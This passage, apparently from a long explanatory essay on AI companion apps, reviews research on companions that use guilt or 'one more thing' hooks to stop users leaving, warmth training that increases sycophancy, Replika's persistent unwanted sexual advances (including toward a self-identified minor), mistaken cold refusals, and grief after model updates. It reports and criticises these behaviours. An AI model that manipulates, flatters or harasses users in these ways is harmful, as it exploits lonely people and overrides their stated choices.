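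Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chats, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the study examined how companion apps respond to it.

The study tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two coders classified the companions' replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

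The coders identified six tactics. The rarest, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3% of cases. The researchers tested the other five on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion running on GPT-4, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep talking. In another, 1,137 people read a goodbye and the companion's answer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

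| Companion's answer | Share of manipulative answers in the apps | Messages people sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something worth staying for: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restrains the user: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
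| Complains that it's too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claims to be hurt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Every tactic kept people talking. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after "one more thing". It looks so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. The same tactic raised the average time people stayed from 16 seconds to 98. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on much of a relationship.

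Curiosity explained the extra messages after "one more thing", and anger contributed for all five tactics, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment didn't explain them. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. Many people were polite. One, whose companion had grabbed them by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST."

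The most effective tactic, "one more thing", was also the one people minded least. It made no significant difference to how inclined they were to quit, whereas claims of hurt and attempts at restraint made them much more inclined to. A company that tracked only messages and cancellations would therefore see more messages and no rise in cancellations. But people in the second experiment were judging a two-line exchange with an imaginary app, and neither experiment measured whether people came back the next day.

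The word "manipulation" fits some of these replies better than others. The most common type was "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at the door without meaning to manipulate you. Still, participants rated all five types as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Unlike a friend, the software won't miss you when you leave, and it uses the line to keep you there.

De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the replies. A company may have written them into the instructions, or training for engagement may have favoured them. They may also come from the characters, since the researchers picked popular ones on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend may be behaving as its author intended. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that a companion can let people go, but it was built for a different purpose, so it isn't a controlled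 comparison.

### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Kindness might be part of the problem, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher argued in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). *Nature* published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in 2026. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions with checkable answers.

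The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average was 7.4. The researchers also added personal remarks and mistaken beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

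| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The extra errors were most common when the user was sad or mistaken, which is when a person might most want a companion to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and avoiding contradiction go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other.

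They also checked whether any retraining would have done the same damage. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the originals. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge, so they had not become worse at everything.

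Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They also trained models on the original replies with no change of tone, a comparison the first study lacked. This did at least as much damage as warm training. One Llama model's score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They attribute the damage to the mismatch between rambling ChatGPT conversations and short factual tests.

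Their objection is a good one, but it doesn't refute the original finding. They used only small models, and training that didn't change the tone also lowered the mathematics scores of two of the three. Damage that broad could easily hide a smaller effect of warmth. Their sycophancy test could show little further harm, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before the training.

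A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports Ibrahim and colleagues. Shi and colleagues used training examples that suited the tests and made all the replies warm. All three models then scored lower on a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure, falling from 50% to 27% in the worst case. When the researchers varied the tone by topic instead, every model did better than its warm version. Warmth probably does some harm when a company applies it everywhere, but it is still unclear how much of the original 7.4 points it accounts for.

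### Rewarding longer-term benefit

OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o episode by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The obvious correction is to reward what helps people later. A company could ask Mara's user a month later whether she and her sister had made up, and train on that answer as well as on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

None of these studies tested this, and doing so would be difficult. Few users would answer, and the company would have to work out which of several thousand messages had affected the outcome. It would also have to choose the right outcome. Renewed subscriptions are a long-term measure, but training for them would reward dependence as readily as benefit, and people in the sycophancy experiments said they were more likely to return to the model that flattered them.

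A smaller step a company can take now is to exclude anything a user writes after saying goodbye from its engagement figures. It can also repeat the goodbye test on its own product before each release. Two hundred scripted farewells cost very little, and the test would have caught the problem in five of the six apps.

### Penalising flattery

The preference formula shows why a penalty for flattery has to be accurate. In Mara's case the agreeing reply is ahead by 0.41. If the company subtracts 0.3 and β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing still about triple. If it subtracts 0.5, they fall to about 40% of the original odds. The penalty also has to apply to flattery but not to deserved agreement, or the companion will argue with people who are right.

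Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar problem with instructions. When they told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all eight. But the replies also became colder, and more of them ignored or misrepresented what the user had confided. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 41.8% of the relevant conversations, up from 5.5%. That makes the instruction a poor fix for a companion, since a user who has just described a humiliation could get a correct answer that doesn't acknowledge it.

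They also advise against using their judge as a reward in training. A model trained on the judge's scores would learn to satisfy the way the judge applies the rules, so the scores would no longer show whether it still flattered users.

### Separating warmth from agreement

Replies can seem warm without flattery. In the user study in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They found the critical replies least warm, but once a reply was supportive and somewhat balanced, more flattery didn't make it seem warmer. A company that relies on thumbs-up data may therefore overestimate what it would lose by making its companion more honest.

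Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a third set of instructions along these lines, telling the models to hold a sound position under pressure and to recognise what the user had disclosed.

| Model | Instructions | Sycophantic failures | Failures to acknowledge the user properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Both aims | 24.9% | 0.9% |
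| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Both aims | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined instructions are the best of the three for a companion, even though they leave more sycophancy than the strict ones. The researchers tuned them against their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. The test was also short, at five replies. Persona instructions become less effective as a conversation grows, and instructions to be honest may well do the same.

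Training could make the behaviour more durable. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues tried a similar approach, with firm replies to false claims and warm ones to people in distress. In the Llama model, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, so the model still agreed about nine times in ten.

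Their method gives each topic one tone, but Mara's user needs two at once. A good reply might be, "That's a miserable silence to sit in. But it was her news, and you should ring her." The user may still give it a thumbs-down. A company that wants Mara to write such replies has to accept lower ratings on some evenings, and should probably stop promising that she is always on the user's side.

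## Refusals, safety filters and unwanted advances

Companies train AI companions to please people, but a companion may still refuse something the user thought the relationship allowed. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a ChatGPT user complained that the chatbot wouldn't comment on how they looked in a photo. Companions can also fail in the opposite way, by doing something the user never wanted.

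*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) found both failures in reviews of Replika. One user had chosen the "brother" setting so that the app wouldn't flirt with them, but it flirted anyway. Another couldn't mention a somewhat sexual problem because the app reserved such topics for paying subscribers. A stricter filter might have stopped the flirting, but the second user still would have been unable to ask for help.

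### How companies enforce boundaries

| Method | How it works | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model learns in training to decline certain requests | The companion declines, often in a stock phrase |
| Filter | A separate program scores the user's message or the model's reply and blocks it above some threshold | A notice replaces the reply |
| Age-based setting | The company applies stricter rules to accounts it believes belong to minors | Some kinds of role-play don't work |
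| Safety routing | The software passes a sensitive message to a different model | The voice changes, sometimes for a single reply |

Models used to be trained either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. A companion trained this way can decline one part of a request and still respond to the rest.

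Age-based settings work best when the rule is simple. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company's rules for users aged 13 to 17 tell ChatGPT to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play in these tests. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert reached the parent.

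Recognising distress is hard partly because real crises are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from people in acute distress. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 messages correctly and 999 by mistake, so about eleven in twelve flagged messages are false alarms. Raising the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of ordinary messages would cut the false alarms to about 100, but if it then caught only 60 of the real cases, it would miss 40 instead of 10. The same trade-off applies to any detector of something rare.

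### One question in two conversations

Suppose a user has spent the evening writing a sea story with Mara, a fictional ship's cook, and asks, "How long would a man last in the water in November?" Mara replies, "Not long, love. That's why we wore the jackets."

Now suppose the user had written twenty messages earlier that nobody would notice if they were gone. They ask the same question, and this time the reply is, "I can't help with that. It sounds like you may be going through a difficult time. Please consider contacting a crisis line."

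The question is harmless by itself, but the earlier message changes what it might mean. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make this kind of connection. The warning sign can also come from a different chat, because a separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. A user may therefore be unable to find the reason for a refusal in the current conversation.

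OpenAI tested this on deliberately difficult cases spread over several conversations. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others. In everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about the average chat, but we can't learn much from it about the occasional user who gets a mistaken refusal. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors.

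Mara's user sees none of this. Her name is still there, but the reply no longer calls them "love" or mentions the sea. When a friend turns formal just after you confide in them, you tend to conclude that you said something wrong. A user who was only writing a story has been treated as a patient, and one who did need help has lost the voice they trusted when they most needed it.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

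In August 2025 OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in response to what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. On 2 September it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon move some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

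Users noticed the router before OpenAI announced that it was running. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September, when someone reported on X that ChatGPT was silently sending messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said that the system chooses a model for each message, that any switch is temporary and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

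Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out is much broader than acute distress. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a partner talks about emotional topics much of the time, so a router with this trigger could interrupt the relationship every day.

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes many Reddit threads by paying customers who wanted to stay with the model they had chosen. In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained that the switches changed the "tone, depth, intensity, and expressive quality" of emotional conversations. The user who had asked about their photo also asked whether OpenAI planned an opt-out. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so they don't show how many users minded.

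Some critics objected more to the secrecy than to the caution. *AI Craziness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that OpenAI meant to protect people but accuses it of taking away the experience they wanted "while pretending not to". The post argues that OpenAI should either let people opt in to GPT-4o and tell them openly when a guardrail requires ending a conversation, or withdraw the model with fair warning.

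OpenAI did make the switches more visible. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), another forum thread, quotes OpenAI's explanation of a note that sometimes appears under a reply. The note says "Used GPT-5", followed by a sentence about handling sensitive topics with extra care. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. GPT-5 Instant would now answer sensitive messages from people using a non-reasoning model.

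Later that month OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI itself defined what counted as unsatisfactory, and the tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) include one for emotional reliance. Some companion users want replies that would score badly on such a test.

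It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models when a conversation becomes emotional. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, ordinary chats have run on GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free users since October. OpenAI's announcement about safety summaries focuses on making ChatGPT's own models more careful, which would make a separate safety model less necessary. Users could still notice an abrupt change of voice, because a single model can also turn formal when it detects risk.

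### Unwanted advances on Replika

Namvarpour and colleagues started with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed 51,730 that were very short or very long, then kept the 35,105 that a sentiment program classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, defined as unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Human annotators checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

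The researchers then sorted the 800 reviews by what had happened. A review could belong to several groups, and 317 gave too little detail to classify. The examples below are paraphrases, because the researchers reworded the reviews so that nobody could trace the writers.

| Complaint | Reviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion persisted | 177 | It kept making advances after the user had said no several times |
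| Unwanted photos | 106 | It demanded a photo so that it could "check" the user's location |
| Flirting as a sales pitch | 93 | It started a sexual conversation, then asked the user to subscribe |
| Safety measures failed | 85 | It pursued a relationship however often the user downvoted it |
| Early advances | 79 | By the seventh message it had "missed" the user and was offering blurred lingerie pictures |
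| Disturbing role-play | 23 | It continued to sexualise a user who had said they were a minor |

The 800 reviews make up 2.3% of the negative ones, but this doesn't mean that 2.3% of users had such an experience. Most people never review an app, and those who do are often unusually pleased or angry. Dividing 800 by Replika's more than 10 million registered users would be just as misleading, because it would count everyone who stayed silent as having no complaint. There may also be more than 800 such reviews. The researchers excluded long reviews to save money, and these may contain the most detailed complaints. GPT-3.5's labels closely matched the annotators' on a trial set of 500, but nobody checked the rest of the reviews it didn't flag.

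A study of Replika's messages supports the reviewers. *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises the study, which analysed 35,290 conversation excerpts and classed 34.3% of the harmful cases as harassment and violence. This isn't a rate among users or conversations either, and the category includes encouragement of violence. But the finding makes it unlikely that the reviewers were simply misreading friendly messages.

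The timing of the complaints suggests that they resulted from the company's decisions. Complaints surged in September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. At first, only female avatars sent erotic ones. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of all reviews in December 2022, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end before then.) Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023.

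Namvarpour and colleagues describe harassment by AI as an inadvertent result of flawed training data and design. That is plausible when a model ignores the word "no", but much less plausible when it offers a blurred picture with a price, because it can't do that unless someone has built the feature.

Training may also have contributed. The company fine-tuned its model on user feedback, and research cited in the paper suggests Replika's main users were young men. If people who enjoyed the flirting rated it highly, preference training could have made the model flirt more with everyone, including users who wanted the companion to act as a brother. The reviews can't show whether this happened.

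### When breaking character protects the user

Some conversations shouldn't continue as they are. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports on ChatGPT users who developed delusions, which can happen when a chatbot affirms grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. For these users, a warm and consistent character is part of the danger. Abruptly telling them that the companion is software and that nobody is coming may hurt, but it gives them a chance to check their beliefs. One chatbot in Chu and colleagues' collection sent "Goodbye" to a suicidal user, when an impersonal crisis message would have been far better.

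A cold refusal can also make people less safe. If a companion turns impersonal when a user writes "I'm so tired of all this", the user may write "I'm fine" next time, and the software will have fewer signs of distress to detect. Some of Danisan's interviewees became more guarded because a chatbot forgot things. Refusals may have the same effect. This is a guess, but it's a reason not to treat every false alarm as harmless.

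A company can change what a companion is willing to do without changing how it sounds, and vice versa. Mara, for example, can decline to discuss cold water in her usual voice. Dropping the character completely is justified when the danger seems immediate, because the user has to understand that the warning isn't part of the story, and the phone number has to be real. For ordinary sadness, it does more harm than good. The company should therefore require much stronger evidence of danger before dropping the character than before making the character more careful.

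### Refusing in the companion's own voice

Mara might have replied, "I'm not going to answer that tonight. You told me earlier that nobody would notice if you were gone. Are you safe right now?" This withholds the same information as the stock refusal, but it shows that she was listening, and a user who really was writing a story can easily say so.

The evidence for this is indirect. Pulipaka and colleagues aimed their combined instructions at flattery, not refusals, but their results suggest that a model can be firm without becoming cold.

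The approach works less well when the limit is only a company rule. If Mara refuses a sexual scene with "I don't feel like it", the user hears a partner's rejection and may try to change her mind. "I can't do that in this app, but I'm not going anywhere" is more accurate, although only the company can keep the promise to stay. A separate filter should still check the reply, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character were at first more willing to answer harmful requests.

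### Explaining the limit

A companion app can use a short note outside the character's speech to tell the user who or what has changed. OpenAI already shows a similar notice for requests that might involve hacking or biological weapons. The notice mentions additional safety checks and sometimes offers a faster model. OpenAI explains on its help page that seeing a notice doesn't in itself mean the company has found a violation. A companion app could write, "A different model answered this message because it mentioned self-harm. Mara's settings haven't changed."

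Such a note deals with the user's suspicion that the companion has turned against them, but it can't make up for a worse reply. The person who complained about losing tone and depth could already see the "GPT-5 used" label. People can also learn from a detailed explanation which words to avoid, and someone who was joking may resent being told that they sounded suicidal. The note should probably name the general topic and leave out what set off the detector. It should also appear automatically, because most people won't think to ask a companion they treat as a friend which model it is.

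### Limits that the user sets

Namvarpour and colleagues propose that users set soft and hard limits at the start and that the companion remember them. They also suggest a "foolproof" safeword. They didn't test these ideas. Replika already had relationship modes, some of which users paid for, as well as downvotes and commands to stop, and people reported that it ignored all of them.

The likely weakness is that the model itself had to interpret these signals. A language model processes "stop" as more text to continue from, and in a role-play it may treat the word as part of the scene. A safeword works more reliably if ordinary software checks for it before the message reaches the model, and ends the scene when it appears. A limit such as "no flirting" needs to be included in every input to the model, and a filter needs to check each reply against it.

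If a model flirts in 2% of its replies to people who asked for a friend, someone who gets 50 replies a day will receive one unwanted advance a day on average. A filter that catches 95% of them would reduce that to about one every 20 days, which is a large improvement but still not what someone who chose "brother" as the companion's role expects.

The filter also has to distinguish advances from discussion of related topics. A user who forbids flirting may still want to talk about a bad date or an assault, and a filter that blocks sexual words would prevent those conversations, as Replika's paywall did. The limit should apply to what the companion initiates.

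Users can't set every boundary themselves. OpenAI's rules for its models have a top level that no user or developer can override. Since October 2025, that level has included a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages ChatGPT from language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on it, even when they see it as a companion. ChatGPT therefore shouldn't act as a jealous, exclusive partner, whatever settings a user chooses.

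### Asking before intimate content

Namvarpour and colleagues also borrow the idea of affirmative consent from feminist writing, where consent has to be voluntary, informed, specific, easy to withdraw and not a burden to give. A single "romance" switch isn't specific, because a user who agrees to a romance hasn't agreed to everything the companion might do in role-play. One reviewer paid $5 for Replika's romantic partner mode and then complained that the companion assaulted them in role-play.

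A companion could ask before a conversation becomes more intimate than the user has already accepted. Asking before every message would ruin the mood for people who do want a romance, and so could the regular check-ins the researchers suggest, if the app overdoes them. The app also shouldn't tie the question to a purchase, because a lonely person may find it hard to refuse a companion that says it misses them and then offers a subscription.

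The app also has to remember a refusal. One reviewer complained that Replika constantly requested sex, and a consent prompt that returned every evening would repeat the problem. After one "no", the companion should drop the subject until the user brings it up.

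## Model updates and shutdowns

When Replika's owner restricted sexual features in early 2023, complaints about unwanted advances fell sharply. The change also ended romances that other users had paid for and wanted to keep. Many of them reacted as people do when a partner leaves, although they could still talk to their companion. Companies have since altered or closed many other companions, and users have often reacted similarly.

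### Replika's update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes these terms and how Replika responded. The company tightened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play, in every country and without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject." The feature had been part of a subscription that cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life.

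Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote on Reddit and Discord that they were in crisis, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Even people on free accounts, who had never had the feature, reported that their companion's personality had changed.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let only users who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion, including erotic role-play. Italy fined Replika's parent company €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned there, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

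### Why a software change can feel like losing someone

Suppose Mara's user writes, "Home late tonight, don't wait up." For a year Mara has answered such messages with something like "I'll leave soup on the stove." Then the company moves Mara to a newer model, and she replies, "Thanks for letting me know! Have a safe trip home."

Mara has the same description and memories but now runs on a different model. The user knows Mara only by how Mara behaves, so to her, the Mara who left soup on the stove is gone.

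De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same individual. They base the idea on research into how people judge whether someone is still the same person. People give the most weight to deep traits such as morality and personality, and a change in these seems more disruptive than a change in memories. For example, a father who turns cruel may seem less like himself than one who forgets birthdays. Studies found the same pattern in how families saw relatives with neurodegenerative diseases.

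How the companion treats a particular user probably matters too. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that people recognise an agent by three kinds of information: how it looks and sounds, what it is usually like, and who it is in relation to them. A shared joke about something the two did together belongs to the third kind. Ru argues that some features count far more than others when people judge whether an agent is still the same after a change. The theory is about robots and comes without new data, but it would explain why a user might accept a new avatar and grieve the loss of a shared joke.

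Ru also suggests that people judge a change differently when they have taken part in it, which fits the anger of the Xingye user whose friend turned flirtatious without her having a say. But the company usually makes the change alone. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "relational precarity". Users invest in what feels like a lasting relationship, while the company can alter or withdraw the software it depends on. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this vulnerability alongside what looks like its opposite, the relationship's lack of a natural endpoint. Without one, the relationship usually ends because of something outside the conversation, and nothing in the conversation prepares the user for it.

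### How much users expect to grieve

De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users from Reddit to rate eight relationships for closeness, satisfaction and support. On all three measures, they rated their Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member. In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things no longer existed and rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. The average was 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika also scored above a favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character.

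The same people expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing their Replika. The difference appeared only in questions about mourning, which suggests they weren't just using "mourning" as a stronger word for annoyance.

Participants in both surveys came from online communities of Replika enthusiasts. Those in the first survey felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and De Freitas and colleagues suspect they were more reclusive than most people. The surveys therefore describe committed users, who are also the people an update is most likely to hurt.

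### What users wrote after the updates

The researchers also studied real reactions to the Replika update. They collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and had a program classify each one as positive, negative or neutral.

| Average per day | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts | 24 | 60 |

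After the removal of erotic role-play in February, the share of negative posts on the forum rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed high for most of the month. The researchers checked whether posts might become more negative every February or after any update. The share hardly moved in the same weeks of 2022, and it didn't rise after a June 2023 update that introduced a feature called Ask Replika.

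Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which is fewer than one post in 150. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the program had classified as sad, and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to the loss of the companion. Posts classified as joyful also increased, mainly because people were joking, sharing ways around the filter or remembering better days.

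In 2026 the same team published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covering 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika. For ChatGPT it rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Of the posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

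The daily averages in the working paper imply that about 25% of Replika posts were negative before the update, compared with 13% in the published study. Both put the share at about 38% afterward, so the working paper shows a smaller increase, probably because the team selected or classified the posts differently. Posting also quadrupled, so some of the increase may have come from unhappy people who hadn't posted before rather than from regular posters becoming unhappier.

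### When an improvement does the damage

Companies usually introduce a new model as an improvement, and technically it often is. In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 302 users of companion apps imagine one of three updates. In the first, the companion didn't change. In the second, it got better at understanding emotional remarks and staying on topic. In the third, inspired by the film *Her*, it could talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them.

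| Imagined update | Feels like a different companion (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better understanding | 46 | 21 |
| In love with hundreds of users | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both upgraded companions were more capable. Even the harmless upgrade made the companion seem considerably less like itself, but people mourned much more when the upgrade also made them less special. In a sense the third scenario is already true, since one model writes the replies of many users' companions. Users seem able to tolerate this as long as nobody points it out.

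### GPT-4o's removal and return

The same pattern followed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Boles describes GPT-5 as reportedly colder and less sycophantic, which was a sensible correction after ChatGPT's flattery that April. But users protested that they had lost a friend. Huiqian Lai's 2026 study of the #Keep4o campaign, which Do and colleagues summarise, found that people relied on GPT-4o in practical ways and were also attached to it as a companion they couldn't replace. How they judged the change depended a good deal on whether they still had a choice.

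OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, so some of them were still using it when safety routing began that September. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The figures for ChatGPT are harder to interpret because GPT-4o was first removed only briefly, so the 30 days after the update include both its removal and its return. The rise from 20% to 33% might have been larger if GPT-4o had remained unavailable, although some of the negative posts were presumably ordinary complaints about a new product.

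### When the whole service ends

Users can try to coax a changed companion back to its old character, but after a shutdown they have no companion to talk to. Jaime Banks collected written responses from 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time its developer closed it in 2023. According to Do and colleagues' summary, most found the loss emotionally complex, and users often described it as a literal or metaphorical death. Many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform.

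Moxie was a small robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, shut down after a funding round collapsed. Bengisu Cagiltay and colleagues found that the closure placed heavy emotional and technical burdens on families, who presumably had to explain to young children why their robot friend had stopped talking.

Sometimes a government causes the change. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void" after a national policy against AI services that encourage emotional dependence took effect in July 2026. Protest is less likely to help these users than it was to help GPT-4o's subscribers, because companies can't simply reverse a government decision.

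Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its future is still uncertain. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* connects the filing with lawsuits by families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. Users had already lost characters that the company deleted because copyright holders objected to them. In late 2025, the company also limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed their access to it.

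Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A judge had already made Character.AI name the buyer's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, when Dent (2026) called the buyer a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court will consider both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

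If the court approves the sale, adult users of Character.AI will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, which is the best outcome on offer for someone attached to a character. The attorneys general of 42 states object to the transfer of those chats and have moved to block the sale. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports their estimate that the data include more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company has since said that it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That protection depends on Character.AI knowing which users are under 18, and the teenagers it does identify won't be able to keep using their accounts under the new owner.

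Adult users may want the transfer but object to its terms. The company could ask each user whether to hand over their chats, export them or delete them. The company said in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it was seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows, so users may find it hard to hold the new owner to the old owner's promises. The buyer has said it will maintain the platform's safety and privacy standards.

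### Comparing thirty disruptions

Each case study covers only one event, so it can't easily show which features of a change cause harm. Do and colleagues therefore collected 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 and sorted them by what the users lost.

| Type of disruption | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
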